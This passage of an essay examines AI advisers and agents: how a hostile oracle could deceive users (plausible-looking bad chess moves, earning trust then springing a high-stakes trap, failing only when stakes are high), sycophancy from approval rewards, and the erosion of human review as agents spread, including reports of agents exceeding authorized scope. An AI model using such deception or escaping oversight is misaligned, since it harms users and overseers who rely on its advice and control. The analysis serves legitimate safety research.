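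An invented case shows how knowledge can get lost between a model and its user. Patients with a certain illness have a bad headache and a stiff neck. The model includes the right illness in its list of possibilities for 90 per cent of patients who mention both symptoms, and for none who mention only the headache. Sixty per cent think of mentioning the neck. Of those who receive a list with the right illness on it, 70 per cent pick it out. The share of patients who end up with the right answer is:

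0.60 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.38

Tested alone, with both symptoms typed in, the model would score 90 per cent. If it asked every patient about the neck, the share of patients who picked the right illness would rise to 63 per cent (0.90 × 0.70). If it also explained the list so well that everybody picked the right illness when it was listed, the share would reach 90 per cent.

To ask about the neck, the AI must consider that a patient might not mention it, and to explain the list, it must anticipate how he will read it. This fits a central claim in Yudkowsky's argument about summarizing plans, that an adviser can't present an answer well without a model of the person receiving it.

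It supports only part of that claim. The violinist's software failed because nobody had told it how much she valued her hearing, whereas the patient with the stiff neck and his adviser both want the right diagnosis. The adviser needs to know what the patient knows and how he reads, and it could know this without any view about what is good for him. A fixed questionnaire would be enough for a single illness, but a chatbot that answers questions on every subject has to work out for itself what a user has probably left out.

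### Telling a helpful adviser from a hostile one

People could protect themselves from bad advisers if they could recognize them. Participants in the persuasion experiments could not tell who was giving them false information, but they had only a few minutes and little at stake. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a more demanding test.

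A chess player receives advice from an AI that plays far better than he does. Its developers have trained it either to help him win or to make him lose. He knows the odds but not which adviser he has, and the odds are bad enough that he would do better to ignore all its suggestions than to follow them all. He commits to each move before hearing the advice, then either keeps it or switches to a suggested one, so the experimenters can see exactly when the advice changes his mind. Training the advisers takes millions of games, so an AI would have to stand in for the player at first. Humans could take over once the advisers were ready.

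The most informative result would be the probability of friendly advice below which the player stops listening. If he can still use advice that has only a 20 per cent chance of being friendly, people have better prospects with an untrustworthy oracle than if he has to ignore any advice with less than a 40 per cent chance.

Both kinds of adviser have to understand how people see a chessboard. The hostile one must recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, since an obvious blunder would expose it. The friendly one can't always recommend the best move, because that move may look strange and arouse suspicion. It may have to suggest a weaker move that the player can understand, so mistrust can make even a friendly adviser's advice worse.

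Miller and colleagues also described a simpler game, presented here with added figures. A player opens two of ten doors, and before each choice an adviser who knows what is behind them recommends one. One door hides a prize of 100, another a prize of 10, and the others nothing. If the first recommendation leads to the 100, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would not have directed him to the larger prize.

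Now put a trap behind one of the empty doors. It costs him 1,000, but only if he opens it second. If the large prize earned his trust, a hostile adviser would gladly give it up to lead him into the trap, so finding the prize no longer proves anything. Suppose he thinks the adviser is 60 per cent likely to be friendly. If he takes its second recommendation, he can expect:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −394

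If he instead picks one of the nine remaining doors at random, he loses 110 on average. He should ignore the advice, even though it probably comes from a friend. He should follow it only if he is more than about 88 per cent sure that it does.

A long record of good advice on small matters would be weak evidence about a hypothetical adviser that could recognize when the stakes were high, because it could choose to fail only then. A route planner can't choose when to fail, so its record is better evidence. A chatbot's record is hard to interpret because it includes its users' approval.

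Miller and colleagues reported no results. *Deception Chess* describes the first of a series of games with human advisers that grew out of a suggestion by Yudkowsky. The player faced the chess program Komodo 12 and had three advisers, one honest and two deceptive. Somebody else had assigned their roles at random and told them in private. With several advisers, the player can compare their arguments. A deceptive adviser is also at a disadvantage because he can't easily withdraw a move that is bad only for subtle reasons, whereas an honest one can offer an acceptable alternative. But a single game can't show how often people detect deception, and a human adviser lacks the enormous advantage in skill that the original proposal requires.

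Miller and colleagues conceded that practice with chess advisers would be no use against an oracle that could manipulate its users' minds to make them act against their own interests.

### What a Friendly goal system would change

Yudkowsky designed Friendliness for the case of an adviser that aims to influence people against their interests. On his account, a Friendly AI would refuse even its own programmers if their request was wrong, so it would also refuse to mislead voters for a campaign manager. A rule against false statements would achieve less, because a campaign could still overwhelm people with carefully chosen truths. In the persuasion experiments, accurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as inaccurate ones. But a Friendly AI would also have to decide which persuasion does harm. Some people who gave 20 pence to Save the Children were probably glad they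 did, and others may have felt pressured.

Friendliness would also help with the reward for approval, provided that the AI treats approval as evidence about what is good for a user and doesn't aim at approval itself. Say that users approve of a flattering reply 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it does them any good. Their approval then carries no information about whether it helped. Say that they approve of a frank reply 75 per cent of the time if it helps them and 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't. An AI that began with even odds that a frank reply had helped should raise its estimate to 60 per cent when the user approves (0.75 / 1.25). Training that simply rewards approval would favour flattery here, because 80 per cent is higher than either figure for frankness. (All these figures are invented.)

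Present-day developers use ratings to form whatever goals a chatbot has, so they can't first give it the goal of helping people and then let it interpret the ratings in light of that goal. Bengio and his colleagues avoid the problem differently, by never training their Predictor on how people react to its answers. Sycophancy is thus a good reason to change how developers reward an adviser, but it doesn't show that the adviser must be Friendly.

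Misunderstanding is the harm that Friendliness addresses least. A Friendly adviser would have a reason to check that the patient had mentioned everything and understood the answer, but it might still lack the skill to do so. A kind doctor who speaks unclearly may help a patient less than a leaflet that has been tested with other patients.

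## Whether advisory systems stay advisory

Everyone in these experiments could ignore the AI, because a person had to act on its advice. If the advice takes effect without a person deciding to act on it, the system is an agent, and Yudkowsky's 2001 definition then applies to it. An advisory system can become an agent when somebody writes software that carries out its recommendations. It can also become one in practice when a person still approves each recommendation but no longer checks it.

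### A program that follows the advice

Developers now turn language models into agents with much the kind of "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky. The program needs a goal that someone has written down, a record of what has happened so far, and access to some other software. It then repeats four steps:

1. Send the model the goal and the record, and request the next step.
2. Carry out the step the model recommends.
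3. Add the result to the record.
4. Stop if the model reports that the goal is met. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose a charity's website has stopped accepting donations, and the goal is to fix it. The model recommends reading the error log. The program opens the log, which shows that a security certificate has expired, and adds this to the record. The model then recommends renewing the certificate, and the program renews it. A test donation of £1 then fails because the server is still using the old certificate. The model recommends restarting the server, the next test donation goes through, and the program stops.

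Nobody retrained the model, and each of its replies was a recommendation it could have given to a volunteer at a chat window. But the model and the program together chose and carried out actions to pursue a goal. They could recover from the failed donation because the program fed each result back to the model.

A volunteer would also have been a check. Say that one recommendation in 1,000 would do serious damage and that a long job takes 200 steps (both figures are invented). The chance that the program carries out at least one damaging step is:

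1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18

A volunteer who noticed nine out of ten damaging recommendations would reduce this to 2 per cent.

A tool's advice can lead people to turn it into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best plan within its user's resources should count itself among those resources, and it may be the most effective one. If the charity asks for the cheapest way to keep its website running, the correct answer may well be to connect the model to the server, and the model can give that answer without wanting anything.

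A route planner connected to a self-driving car is part of an agent, but it chooses only among roads. People can connect a chatbot to a mailbox, a bank account or a laboratory. If an adviser far more capable than its users were connected in this way, it would be the kind of machine Yudkowsky was designing for in 2001.

### Approval without checking

The charity could instead make a volunteer approve every step. At first she reads each recommendation carefully, but nearly all of them are right, so she rarely changes anything. Then the charity buys a faster model, which produces more recommendations, and she spends less time on each. After a year she has repaired so few servers herself that she can't easily tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Each of the 200 steps still needs her approval, but if she now notices only one damaging step in ten, the chance that at least one gets through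 is back up to about 16 per cent, almost as high as with no volunteer.

Gwern describes a similar decline in advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess results show when the human has become a liability, but a hospital can't so easily tell whether a doctor who overrules the software is helping. It may therefore keep a useless human check for years or abolish a valuable one.

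### The economic case for agents

In his essay, first published in 2016, Gwern argued that competition would push people to remove the human step deliberately. He relied on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, no software improvement can make the system more than twice as fast.

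The effect grows as the AI improves. In the hypothetical example below, an AI works on a job for 60 minutes, then a person reviews the result for 10.

| Speed of the AI | AI's time (minutes) | Reviewer's time (minutes) | Gain in speed from dropping the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 6 | 10 | 2.7 times |
| 100 times as fast | 0.6 | 10 | 18 times |

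If a firm's reviewer occasionally prevents a disaster, the firm would be foolish to drop her for the first of these gains, but it might accept quite a few mistakes for the last. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the same pressure across the economy, because the tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks.

Gwern added that people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants to be at her destination, and directions are a substitute. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that AI companies are building agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

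Gwern also claimed that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because being able to act lets a system choose what it learns from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. If agents generally have this advantage, Bengio's Scientist AI loses some ability by learning from a fixed set of data.

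But many of Gwern's examples are programs that choose which part of a picture to examine or how long to keep computing. These choices direct the program's own computation, as Yudkowsky said any oracle must, and AlphaGo's moves affected only a Go board. A developer could use all of these methods to train an excellent adviser and still leave people to carry out the actions. The economic argument is therefore the stronger reason to doubt that advisory systems will stay advisory. Gwern conceded that laws or the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thought the economic pressure to adopt them would never go away.

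### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could have every advanced capability without building a general agent. He proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, might know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, because translators need such knowledge, and still do nothing except translate. Drexler thought that stronger optimization would narrow its behaviour further, because computing time spent on anything else, including plans for world domination, would be wasted.

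Some of these services would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do anything. Drexler discussed the worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. He pointed out that medical research is already divided among people who run experiments, judge proposals, allocate money and treat patients. Separate AI systems could help with each job, and ethics committees and regulators would still oversee the work. On this view, nobody has a good reason to give one machine the whole problem.

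He also suggested a way to stop an adviser from becoming a manipulator. Let V be the value of a plan if the client follows it, and q the chance that she does. Assume that rejecting the plan is worth nothing. An adviser optimized for results is scored on:

q × V

Drexler's adviser is scored only on V, the value of the results if the client follows the advice. An adviser optimized for actual results is scored on V multiplied by the chance that she follows it. Suppose plan A has a value of 10 but only a 40 per cent chance of acceptance when described frankly, while plan B has a value of 6 and a 90 per cent chance. The adviser optimized for actual results scores 4 for plan A and 5.4 for plan B, so it recommends the worse plan. It could score 8 by exaggerating the merits of plan A until the client is 80 per cent likely to accept it. Drexler's adviser scores 10 for plan A however it describes the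 plan, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

This works only if the score concerns the same client in both cases. If developers averaged results across everyone who followed the advice, an adviser could raise its score by scaring off difficult clients. Drexler warned that competition for users may reward appealing advice over good advice, as happened with flattering chatbots.

He argued that people necessarily slow a process down by taking part in it, but not by setting its objectives or monitoring it. He accepted that firms and armies would let AI control split-second decisions such as missile guidance and trading. But he expected leaders to keep the final choice on high-level strategy, where quality matters more than speed and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options.

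Drexler and Gwern disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks, so he wasn't predicting that AI would only give advice. He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services would make a general agent easier to build, and that somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it. But he denied that ordinary commercial or military goals require one. He may be too optimistic here, since an open-ended agent would suit a customer who simply wants more money and doesn't care how the machine gets it.

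### What people delegated in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude distinguish automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user and the model work on it together. Augmentation accounted for 57 per cent of use in the first report, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts augmentation at 52 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026. By this measure, people delegated only a little more than they had a year before.

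Website use is a poor measure of delegation, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding work was moving to the interface through which other software uses the model. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, made up a growing share of that traffic. If people use another product for the tasks they want to delegate, their use of the website will look no less collaborative than before.

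Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that the model carried out by itself, and compares delegation across products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat product or in Cowork, another Anthropic product, took 13 rounds. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. A classifier rated the model's autonomy in making decisions from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. A gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet, one of the company's models, so the software around a model seems to affect delegation more than the choice of model does.

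These are one company's figures about its own products, and a single prompt doesn't prove that nobody read the finished post. The same report partly supports Drexler. Within chat and Cowork, conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about work from the worst-paid third. People apparently stay more involved when the work is worth more, even though the model also writes more.

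### Whether reviewers kept up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is merged. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it had labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

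The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company relied increasingly on software for reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
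| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to both dates, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no written comment from a person rose from about 61 to 245.

So human checking did decrease, much as Gwern predicted, but it's less clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Approval without comment may also mean that a reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security flaws, breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, and developers chose for themselves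 when to start.

Gwern's economic argument has held up well, at least in programming, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. Drexler's case has partly held up. In the retrospective *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model fitted the facts "quite well", although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Most agents of 2026 have limited tasks. But the same general-purpose model can write code, translate a contract and plan a marketing campaign, so the limits come mainly from its instructions and permissions, which a user can often change in a minute. These limits can also fail, and in 2026 laboratories reported agents that had acted outside their authorized scope.

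### Keeping advisers advisory

A law might keep people in charge if competition won't. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argued for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thought the danger came from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wanted governments to prevent that combination, partly by limiting the computing power developers may use, and to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. A protein-folding program isn't general, and a chatbot that only answers has little autonomy. The loop adds that autonomy without any change to the model. A limit on computing power would restrict the most capable advisers as well as the most capable agents, because both can run on the same model.

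Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making*, proposed rules for particular decisions instead. AI would gather information and assess its reliability, and a Board of legally accountable people would decide. The Board could let a certified system act alone, but people could still override it. For example, a self-driving car may brake without human approval, but a judge weighing competing social values should not hand the case to a machine. This arrangement suits courts and hospitals, which already have people who answer for decisions. But Board members may still lack the time to read the file, even though legal responsibility gives them a reason to. Gyöngyössy and colleagues also doubt that people could ever filter all the fake news that machines produce.

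The usual objection to keeping systems advisory is that competitors will build agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers banning agents while supporting language models as tools, but replies that people will make agents anyway. It suggests that it might even be better to speed up agents and slow down models that are good at planning, so that influential agents arrive before there is much planning ability for them to exploit. By 2026 it was too late for this, because people were already running agents on the models that planned best. A ban could still be useful even if some people evade it, since a few weak agents are less dangerous than many strong ones.

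The objection is stronger against voluntary restraint than against law. Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep their human reviewers, with these invented yearly profits for the firm that is choosing:

| | Rival keeps its reviewers | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its reviewers | 10 | 5 |
| Firm drops them | 14 | 7 |

Each firm earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. A fine of 5 reverses this if it is certain to be imposed. A firm that dropped its reviewers would then earn 9 instead of 10 if the other firm kept its reviewers, and 2 instead of 5 if the other firm dropped them too. Both firms might welcome a law imposing such a fine, although neither would keep its reviewers on its own.

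If inspectors detect only one offence in ten, the fine must exceed 40 to cancel the gain of 4. Offences are hard to detect because the loop takes only a few lines of code and a firm can run it in private. A national law also doesn't bind a rival abroad. Aguirre argues that nobody wins a race to build a machine that its makers can't control, so rival governments have a common interest in stopping. That is a good argument for a treaty on superintelligence, but it has less force for an agent that merely handles refunds more cheaply than a competitor's staff.

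A law could more easily cover the decisions where mistakes are worst and speed matters least, which Drexler expected people to keep for themselves anyway. It would have to require more than a signature, since the charity's volunteer approved all 200 steps. An inspector could add known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If a hospital's doctors approve nine out of ten of these errors, its system is an agent even if the hospital officially calls it advisory.
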